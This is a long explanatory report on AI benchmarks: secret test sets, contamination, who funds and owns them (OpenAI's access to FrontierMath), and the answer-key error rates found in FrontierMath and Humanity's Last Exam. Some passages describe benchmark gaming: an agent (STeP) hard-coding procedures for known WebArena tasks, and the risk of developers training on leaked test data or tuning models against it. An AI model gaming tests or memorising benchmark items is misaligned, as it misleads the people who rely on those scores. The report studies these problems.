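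Secrecy also rules out outside audits like the one in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which covered ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven judged success in flawed ways, and seven had flawed tasks. Some of these flaws distorted estimates of an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, far more than any of the drops on GSM1k.

Scale AI keeps GSM1k private but has released 50 of its roughly 1,000 questions, according to the *Math* page where it ranks models on the test. Releasing a sample costs almost nothing extra and lets outsiders judge the style and difficulty of the questions, though it also helps developers who want to write similar training material. Outsiders can't judge the marking from a sample, however. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.4% in the original experiment, where a program extracted the last number from each response, and 95.2%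 on the ranking, where people read the responses to find the answer. That 13-point difference is larger than any model's drop from GSM8k to GSM1k. Test makers can publish their marking code, as Zhang and colleagues promised to do, and still keep the questions secret.

LiveCodeBench makes its problems public and continually adds new ones from coding contests. An evaluator counts only the problems from a chosen period after a model's training cutoff. Contest organisers have already written the problems and thousands of contestants have tested them, but the team had to write software to collect them. It also used GPT-4 Turbo to help create test cases where a website kept its own hidden. Users have to trust the cutoff date that a developer states, or use the model's release date if there isn't one.

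LiveBench regularly replaces its questions and keeps the new ones secret for a short time. The company Abacus.AI sponsored it and employed the first four authors. Their co-authors included researchers at New York University, Columbia, and the universities of Maryland and Southern California. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest, so the whole test should be replaced in about six months. The team holds back the new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the test is always private. Many questions take little work to make. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else.

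Renewing the questions creates regular work because models have to answer the new ones before anyone can compare their scores. White and colleagues planned to test at most 50 models on 200 questions a month, or 10,000 answers, which they said their institutions could easily afford. Princeton's researchers paid an average of $1.84 per agent run, so 10,000 runs would cost about $18,000 a month. White and colleagues were optimistic about staff time, since the published paper has results for models from November 2024 but mentions only two updates after LiveBench's launch in June. The project did continue, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, used recent LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 tasks.

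A test's maker can publish the questions and keep only the answers secret. NovelQA, a test about the contents of long novels, does this. Developers run their own models and upload the responses to a website for marking. The maker spends very little, but has to keep the marking service running and trust developers not to have people answer the questions.

Keeping the questions private as well does not fully solve this problem. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k and wrote that they believed developers do not typically train on such queries. As a precaution, they set aside some finished problems that they never sent to anyone. If a model later did much better on the problems it had received than on the reserved ones, that would suggest a leak.

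Withholding the answers protects a test better when the questions are hard. A developer's staff could solve 1,205 arithmetic problems in a few days, but they would need specialists and far more time for research mathematics. Evaluators can avoid showing developers the questions at all if the model is open-weight, because they can run it on their own computers.

### How many benchmarks have a held-out set

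Agents make the problem worse, because their developers can build knowledge of a test into the software around the model. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a test of 812 tasks on copies of popular websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent, with the help of fixed procedures for particular tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, it added a set ending to the web address, which would fail as soon as the site changed its addresses. This was a reasonable design for developers who wanted reusable procedures for known tasks, but STeP's score was a poor guide to how it would do on other websites.

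Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton, then checked 17 agent benchmarks for held-out sets. Seven had none and no indication that one would be added. Of the other ten, only five had a set that suited the benchmark's purpose. They argued that a benchmark meant to measure web browsing in general, for example, should hold out whole tasks, because an agent could handle new examples of a familiar task and still fail at other tasks. Only one of the eight benchmarks with a similarly broad aim met this standard, even though a stated plan to create a suitable set was enough to pass.

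No later audit seems to have repeated this count for agent benchmarks. The closest figure comes from a sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied in 2026, in which 4 of 60 benchmarks were private. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a suitable held-out set can be public. But private tests were clearly still rare among the benchmarks that developers used most.

Leaks still occur. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Princeton group that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one of its own agent set-ups in December 2025. The set-up supplied the model with worked examples, and evidence was found in its logs that test data had leaked into it.

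If so few benchmarks are private, secrecy cannot explain why so many benchmark authors work in industry. At most it could explain who makes a few prominent hard tests, such as FrontierMath.

### Whether secrecy needs an institution

A secret test needs a standing organisation mainly because its keeper cannot let developers run it themselves, and so has to pay for the testing. Princeton's first round of agent tests cost about $4,400 per model for nine benchmarks. At that price, testing all 139 of the 2025 model releases that Baack and colleagues examined would cost about $620,000. Testing only the 20 most important models would cost less than $90,000, but the keeper would need the money again the next year. Once the student who built the test has left, a successor is unlikely to get many publications from running it on yet another model.

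Tests with short answers cost much less to run and may not need a keeper for long. Scale AI's ranking for GSM1k is marked as deprecated from January 2025, about eight months after the paper came out. Five models had passed 95% by then, so the test did little to separate the leaders. The company has since posted the dataset publicly on Hugging Face as *gsm1k*. GPQA and FrontierMath each took about two years to approach their ceilings, which is less time than most doctorates take, so one student could in principle guard a hard test for its whole useful life, particularly as secrecy has not been shown to make tests last longer.

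LiveCodeBench supports the argument better. A university team had found a cheap, open alternative to secrecy, but the updates seem to have stopped after about two years. The collection grew from 511 problems to more than 600 in the conference version of *LiveCodeBench*, and then to 1,055. According to the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru, the newest problems in the official collection as of July 2026 were from April 2025. A model trained on later data may have seen every problem, so the comparison by date no longer works for current models.

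The team may have had no reason to continue updating LiveCodeBench. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists a top score of 90.5% on its *LiveCodeBench* page in September 2026 and says it no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Adding problems of the same difficulty would have kept the test clean but would not have made it useful again. It is unclear whether the updates stopped because the test was becoming too easy or because people had moved on to other work. Newer projects have adopted the method. LiveMathematicianBench, for example, turns recent mathematics papers into multiple-choice questions and is meant to be updated monthly, but its site was last updated in March 2026.

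Universities can also keep test sets secret. Stanford did so with SQuAD, and Agents' Last Exam, a recent hard benchmark led by a university, has a private pool of tasks. Nonprofits and companies have no technical advantage when they test a closed model, because the developer's servers receive the questions no matter who sends them. A large organisation might find it easier to get a developer to agree by contract not to keep the questions, but a university could ask for the same terms.

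The case for secret test sets is strongest when questions are expensive to write. A benchmark is cheap to renew when its material comes from contests, newspapers or scientific papers, but few outside sources regularly produce new graduate-level questions with checked answers. Replacing a sixth of GPQA Diamond every month would mean buying 33 questions at about $600 each, or roughly $240,000 a year. Anyone who cannot afford that has to keep using the original questions, and so has good reason to keep them secret. A university with enough money to buy expert questions could probably keep them secret too.

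## FrontierMath, a nonprofit's benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Epoch AI wanted FrontierMath to use secret questions written by experts, which were expensive to produce. OpenAI, one of the developers whose models the benchmark tests, paid for them. OpenAI owns the original 300 problems and can see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after the benchmark was public, which led to a dispute in January 2025. In 2026, Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the problems, after first estimating that about 5% had errors.

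### From a mathematician's draft to a score

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) required each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Someone who had not done the mathematics had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

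The rule about guessing excludes most of the questions that mathematicians ask each other. It rules out "Is this conjecture true?", for example, because a coin toss gets the answer right half the time. Writers had to create problems whose answer is a large number or a complicated object. One published sample requires constructing a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

A model can reason at length and run short Python programs before submitting a Python function that returns its answer. It scores one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that finds the right answer by a shortcut gets full credit. Epoch allows a million tokens per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the limit before November 2025 was a tenth of that, and models were increasingly reaching it.

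The problems come in four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Tier 4 followed in 2025. Mathematicians wrote or improved most of its 50 problems at a symposium, where a panel of experts tested and approved them. Epoch considers these problems harder to solve by shortcuts than the earlier ones.

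Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models in 2024, and none solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the hardest problems, thought that the best hope of solving them in the near term without a specialist was a graduate student in a related field working with an AI model and algebra software.

### Who was willing to pay

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch's account is the most direct evidence that ordinary research money was hard to find for such a test, but the evidence is weak. Epoch doesn't name the other funders, explain why they didn't pay, or say whether any of them normally funded university research.

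Epoch's accounts make it less clear whether it needed OpenAI's money. Epoch AI (2026) reported that it raised $10.3 million in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, and spent $5 million, 70% more than in 2024. In 2024, when it made FrontierMath, it must have raised about $7.4 million and spent about $2.9 million. The rough estimate of $190,000 to $1.1 million for 300 problems is 6% to 37% of that spending. A project of that size would have strained Epoch's budget, but Epoch was raising more than twice what it spent. Some of the money it raised may have been meant for other projects or later years, and some may have come from OpenAI.

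Epoch operated under another organisation's legal and financial umbrella until early 2025, when it became an independent nonprofit with its own board. It had 21 full-time staff by the end of that year. Donations provide part of its income, and it also took on 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Google DeepMind paid for a report on AI in 2030 and an evaluation of Gemini Deep Think's mathematics, and Elon Musk's xAI paid for a similar evaluation of Grok 4. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and kept full editorial control. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% for Grok 4 and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

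Baack and colleagues sorted benchmark authors by employer, which doesn't show who paid for a benchmark. FrontierMath therefore counts towards the nonprofit and academic shares even though OpenAI commissioned it.

### What OpenAI owned and what contributors knew

OpenAI owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI received all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 randomly chosen problems.

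The public learned about the arrangement in stages:

- **8 November 2024.** Epoch announced FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI. Under the contract it needed OpenAI's permission to do so, and it had asked but not yet received it.
- **20 December 2024.** OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch, which now had permission, added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them.
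- **January 2025.** After critics drew attention to the funding online, Epoch published the terms.

Contributors had followed strict rules to keep their drafts off online services, so that no company could train a model on them. Some then learned that OpenAI had nearly the whole set. Critics pointed out that some mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI, and that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a company. If FrontierMath's contributors did, Epoch's nonprofit status may have helped OpenAI get the problems for less money.

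Other critics, who feared rapid AI progress, worried that OpenAI could use the problems to speed it up, even without training a model on them. A developer that has the questions and answers can test every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's rivals get a score only when Epoch tests one of their models.

Epoch conceded that many contributors had not known about the sponsorship and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable condition of the deal.

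Besiroglu also said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch said in its statement that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, which is what Besiroglu said it did with some mathematicians. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it didn't tell many of them that a company was paying for the work.

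Epoch argued that OpenAI could have access to the problems without training on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Developers also have a good reason to avoid training on a hard test, since they need to know how capable their own models are. But that reason is weaker when a company wants an impressive score to announce, and outsiders had no way to check a verbal agreement. McAleese's denial was more useful than the verbal agreement because it also covered using the data to choose between versions of a model, though it applied only to o1 and o3.

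Epoch's own tests of OpenAI's models later gave lower scores than OpenAI had reported, but the difference is poor evidence of contamination because it could have other causes. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and that it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

### What the held-out problems can settle

The held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score, and Epoch was still finalising the set when it published the terms in January. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that for some time afterwards there seemed to be no public results for it. The commenter had at first been misled by a file labelled "private", which contains all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, including those whose solutions OpenAI has.

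The terms give OpenAI less access to Tier 4, which it also commissioned. The conflict-of-interest statement in the 2024 announcement covers only the first 300 problems, but Epoch AI described the Tier 4 terms in its newsletter in spring 2026. It wrote that OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and could see neither for the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 questions and 237 solutions. These numbers have changed slightly since June, when Epoch removed some problems.

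Epoch AI has reported separate results for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The counts for GPT-5 Pro combine two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
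| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Memorisation would produce the opposite result. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are easier. The three results aren't independent confirmation of this, because the models attempted the same problems.

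But if the held-out problems are easier, they could also hide a leak. A model might have solved even fewer of the other 28 without help. A better test would use another developer's model as a control:

effect of access = (OpenAI model's score on seen problems − its score on held-out problems) − (rival model's score on seen problems − its score on held-out problems)

If a rival model solved 40% of the problems that OpenAI has and 70% of the held-out ones, its gap would be −30 points, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's. The estimated effect of OpenAI's access would then be zero.

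The comparison in Tiers 1–3 is fairer because Epoch chose the held-out problems at random. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher there on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but with only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. Under the formula for memorised answers, a model that had memorised about 17% of the solutions would show a 10-point gap, but luck could easily produce the same gap. The result therefore rules out wholesale memorisation but little beyond that.

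Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which had no access to the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's finding that Anthropic's model scored 88% on the corrected version of Tier 4, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. A model could therefore do very well on FrontierMath without its developer having seen the answers, and owning the answers did not keep OpenAI in the lead.

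A held-out set can't show whether OpenAI used the other problems to choose between experimental models, because a model chosen this way that was really better at mathematics would score higher on both sets. The contributors' complaint that they should have been told who was paying doesn't depend on the scores.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

When FrontierMath came out, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of the problems. They compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but used 10% as a cautious estimate of the total error rate.

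Some of the errors were in the marking. In January 2026, Epoch found that its program had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gave to a Tier 4 problem. The question in another Tier 4 problem was wrong. Epoch also found a mistake in one of the public samples. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but Epoch had marked them wrong.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch released version 2 on 12 June.

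| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Bad luck in the original sample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. Even if the reviewers had checked only 20 problems, they would have had about 3 chances in 10,000 of finding one error or none. The 42% may include minor faults that the first reviewers would not have counted, but a third of the problems had flags for fatal errors, so this can't explain most of the gap either. The reviewers must have missed most of the errors that were there:

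errors found = true error rate × share of errors that reviewers notice

With a true rate of 42%, finding 5% means that they noticed about one error in eight.

A person can check the label on a photograph in a second, but the only sure way to check a FrontierMath answer is to solve the problem independently, which can take a specialist days. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, two days of checking would cost $1,600, more than Epoch's advertised price for writing even the hardest problem. A reviewer with less time can read the author's argument, but may well miss an error in a long calculation or a special case that the question fails to exclude. GPQA did pay specialists to answer each question independently, and found disagreement on about a third of the questions.

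By 2026, models could do some of this checking. If several strong models reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official answer is worth rechecking. This works only once models can solve most of the problems that have no errors, so the errors in a frontier benchmark become easy to find at about the time the benchmark stops being hard. Epoch released the corrected version in June, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in Tier 4.

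The errors also change what the earlier scores meant. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, but if errors meant that no model could get credit for a correct answer on a third of the problems, it was solving about three quarters of the rest. Epoch's October 2025 estimate that 20% of problems were out of reach has the same weakness. Epoch took the roughly 30% that models seemed unable to solve and subtracted 10 percentage points for errors. Subtracting a third would have left nothing. The errors affected comparisons between models less, because every model that solves a problem with a wrong answer key loses a point. Correcting the key tends to raise the strong models' scores together and leave their order much the same.

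On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the tiers no longer differed much in difficulty for the best models. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra has since taken the lead in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

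Secrecy made the errors harder to find, since only 12 of the 350 problems were public and few outsiders could check the rest. It also made Epoch responsible for fixing the errors, which meant going back through 350 research-level problems a year or more after most of the authors had finished. Permanent staff are better suited to that job than doctoral students.

### Problems that nobody has solved

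Epoch released a pilot of FrontierMath's successor in January 2026, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that the benchmark accepts a problem only if a program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution. For example, one problem asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form a structure called the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial qualifies, but no known method could find one. Contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving one of the pilot problems.

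There is no answer to leak, so Epoch can publish the questions and doesn't have to ask anyone to trust a secret file. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch retires the problem. For that reason, it doesn't give percentage scores for individual models. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but it is much less useful for comparing two models. Epoch thinks 10% to 40% of the problems probably have no solution that its verifiers could accept, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

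Nobody has to work out the answer in advance, which removes one expense, but mathematicians still have to choose and explain each problem and help design a verifier for it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work with a grant, and Epoch owns the benchmark outright. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone on the same terms, and buyers have to report any success. By late November 2026, OpenAI was still the only buyer. Epoch depends less on OpenAI than it did for the original FrontierMath. The grant shows that philanthropic money was available for a hard mathematics benchmark by 2026, though Epoch already had a well-known one by then.

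Some of the open problems have also been flawed. In January, Epoch used a question about knots as its example of a potential breakthrough. In July, it removed that question and one other because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution. It removed a third in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed.

Deciding what counts as a success has also been difficult. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems* announced that AI had proved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest category, and planned to publish the solution. Epoch later dropped it as not notable enough. By then Epoch had expanded the benchmark to 50 problems, with a board of three mathematicians to judge their importance.

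People have to decide who deserves credit for a solution, even after a verifier has established that it is correct. In August, a team solved the M23 problem with AI, and one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first credited the humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a long-sought square grid of 1s and −1s, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. In September, Epoch created a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems. It recommends counting these as AI solutions when there are only two categories. The changelog for *FrontierMath: Open Problems* lists only the M23 and Hadamard solutions among the problems Epoch has kept, but the relabelling suggests that the total is higher.

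Epoch's second successor to FrontierMath is closer to an ordinary benchmark. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a set of 68 significant unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from his catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. If solutions later enter the training data, Epoch can drop those problems and compare models on the rest.

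These questions cost very little to write. Erdős had posed them decades earlier, Bloom had catalogued them, and a Google project had translated 50 of the 68 into Lean. Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Running the test costs far more, roughly $20,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than twenty times the price of one pass through SWE-bench Verified. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups raised the model's total to five solved problems. All the attempts, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000. A university mathematician could assemble such a list, but would need a sponsor to test many models on it.

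The strict format probably makes the problems look harder for AI than they are, since a model has to do the mathematics and then translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With fewer restrictions, AI is already solving open problems in bulk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI released in October 2026 on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. At that rate, a single release would include solutions to about three problems from a benchmark of 50 equally hard ones.

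## Humanity's Last Exam and the data companies

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, whereas the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI paid for Humanity's Last Exam themselves. They collected its questions through an open call in autumn 2024, and most respondents were academics. The final version has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. Auditors have judged between 15% and 29% of the answers wrong or disputable, depending on the subject and the method. Scale AI now ranks models, including Meta's, on more than 20 benchmarks, and Meta has owned nearly half of Scale AI since 2025.

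### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Contributors had to supply a question with one short answer or at least five answer choices, along with a full solution. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The organisers first tested each question on the leading models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other OpenAI models if it had no image. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the process.

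| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 70,000 | – |
| Questions that the models failed | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public questions | 2,500 | 42% |

The first row counts attempts, so a contributor who reworded one question five times may account for five of them. The last percentage understates the share of candidate questions the organisers accepted, because it leaves out those they put in a private set.

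The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their fields. According to Scale AI's page *Humanity's Last Exam*, the company found them on Outlier, its platform for freelance experts. In the first round, one to three reviewers commented on each question so that its author could improve it. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the questions for the exam.

Humanity's Last Exam did not require its reviewers to check that the official answers were right. At the roughly $150 a question that GPQA spent on review, checking all 13,000 questions would have cost almost $2 million, about four times the exam's prize pool for contributors.

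The contributors came from more than 500 institutions. Besides academics, the author list includes many independent researchers and a few employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities still supplied most of the expertise, but a nonprofit and a company provided the website, the reviewers and the money. Most of the academics would not be counted under Baack and colleagues' rule, which includes only core contributors.

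### How the filter favours wrong answers

A question can defeat a model because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong. In the second case, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. If questions with wrong answers always pass, the filter changes their share as follows:

share after filtering = e / [e + (1 − e) × h]

Here e is the share of questions contributors try that have wrong answers, and h is the share of sound questions that the models fail.

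If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, all 2,100 would be among the 13,000 questions that passed and went to reviewers, making up 16% of them. At 5%, the share would be 27%. A small error rate among contributors can therefore produce a large one in the exam unless reviewers catch the mistakes.

Better models make this problem worse. In the 3% example, the models fail about 16% of the sound questions. If stronger models failed only 8%, questions with wrong answers would make up 28% of those that passed. Checking a harder exam would therefore cost more, even if its contributors were just as careful.

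One of the disputed questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the target accepts the draft's proposals if the two are the same model. In theory it always accepts them, but the official answer was that it accepts slightly fewer, because computer hardware can introduce small numerical differences. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong. The official answer is defensible for real hardware, which shows how hard it can be to say whether an answer is wrong.

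### What the audits found

The organisers ran two audits before release, each on 200 questions. They recruited students from top American universities to solve the questions in full, and discussed disagreements with the students and the question writers until everyone agreed. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding. They estimate from the second audit that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

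FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, found a higher error rate in biology and chemistry. It used AI and human reviewers to compare the official answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article also reports that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

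The organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. They argued that FutureHouse had relied too much on single reviewers. When they counted a question as faulty if one expert dissented, their figure rose to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer knew a decisive fact that the others had missed, such as a result in a paper published decades earlier. They also argued that some answers came from contributors' own experiments and would not appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

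The argument about single reviewers is convincing and explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. But including a question's author in the discussion may lower the estimate, since authors have a stake in their questions. The point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence. If an answer depends on something only its author has seen, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's different answer is wrong.

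*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of all 2,500 questions by researchers at Alibaba, whose Qwen models the exam measures. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them. They revised 1,143 questions this way and could not settle the remaining 689.

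Many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score, so the 73% figure is not the share of questions that are wrong. The 689 unsettled questions include many in engineering and the humanities, where Zhai and colleagues did not attempt repairs because correct answers are harder to establish.

The paper's scores allow a better estimate. The table covers questions without images, and the last two columns include only questions whose wording or answer changed.

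| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the changed questions, so the changed questions must be about 26% of the total. Most other models' gains give the same share. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower than 26%, unless many unsettled questions are also wrong.

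The revisions raised all five models' scores without changing their ranking. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained about 8 points, no more than its rivals, so the revisions did not obviously favour the company.

The results also fit the idea that the filter favored questions with wrong official answers. After correction, Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed questions right but only 29% of the whole exam. Many of the changed questions apparently entered the exam because their official answers were wrong, not because they were hard. However, Alibaba used models to help find errors, and models are best at exposing errors in questions they can solve, so its method would have produced some of this gap even if the original filter had not.

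Even the revised exam has errors. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) reports an expert recheck of 200 questions that Alibaba had accepted or repaired. Of these, 18 were dropped as unsuitable, and 15 of the remaining 182 had wrong answers. Correcting those 15 turned 11 of the best model's apparent mistakes into correct answers and raised its score by 6 points, a large change on an exam where leading models are often only a few points apart.

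### Corrections and newer versions

The organisers offered rewards for reports of errors until 21 March 2025 and checked each report themselves. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine and removed those that were easy to look up. They drew some replacement questions from a reserve pool. The public exam shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500, with little change in models' scores, and the organisers declared it final in April 2025.

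The number of questions is final, but the organisers still revise the questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling. For the September 2026 edition, they corrected questions with outside experts and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from the held-out set. They want researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling as models approach the highest score that the original's errors allow. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly would score about 85%. The top score on Scale's ranking of the original exam is 54.8%.

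Some researchers already avoid the original version of the exam. *ODSA* (2026), for example, started with the 668 questions that Alibaba had accepted unchanged, removed those with images and tested a method on 50 of the rest. This reduces the risk of errors in the answer key, but 50 questions are far too few to detect small differences between models.

Even with an error-free answer key, the exam would be limited in what it can measure. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to its multiple-choice questions without images in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They found that one general ability explained most of the differences between models, and that a question's subject explained very little. A higher score in chemistry than in physics may therefore be weak evidence that a model is better at chemistry. They also warn that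 these questions may not distinguish well between the strongest models. Multiple-choice questions make up only 24% of the exam, and the other questions may distinguish between those models better.

### What a data company gains from a benchmark

Making a benchmark is much like making training data. Both involve finding people who know a subject, telling them what to write, and having others check the result. Scale AI already had the freelance experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam.

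A well-known test also brings its maker business. The maker's name appears whenever a developer announces a score, and the test can show developers where their models are weak. Other data companies have similar reasons to invest in tests. Mercor built APEX-Agents with the kind of professionals whose work it sells, and Snorkel AI gives grants to outside benchmark makers.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer things that people understand at a glance from a picture or short video. The tasks include working out whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and why someone has stopped running after a bus. Scale made the test with the AI start-up Elorian. Only one of the paper's 29 authors lists a university affiliation, and that author also lists one at Scale.

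Trained annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and each had to pass three rounds of review. The first round left 1,164, the second 559 and the third 522. Reviewers rejected tasks that depended only on sharp eyesight and tasks on which people might reasonably disagree. The team paid people to write more than six tasks for every one it kept, although none of the tasks required a doctorate.

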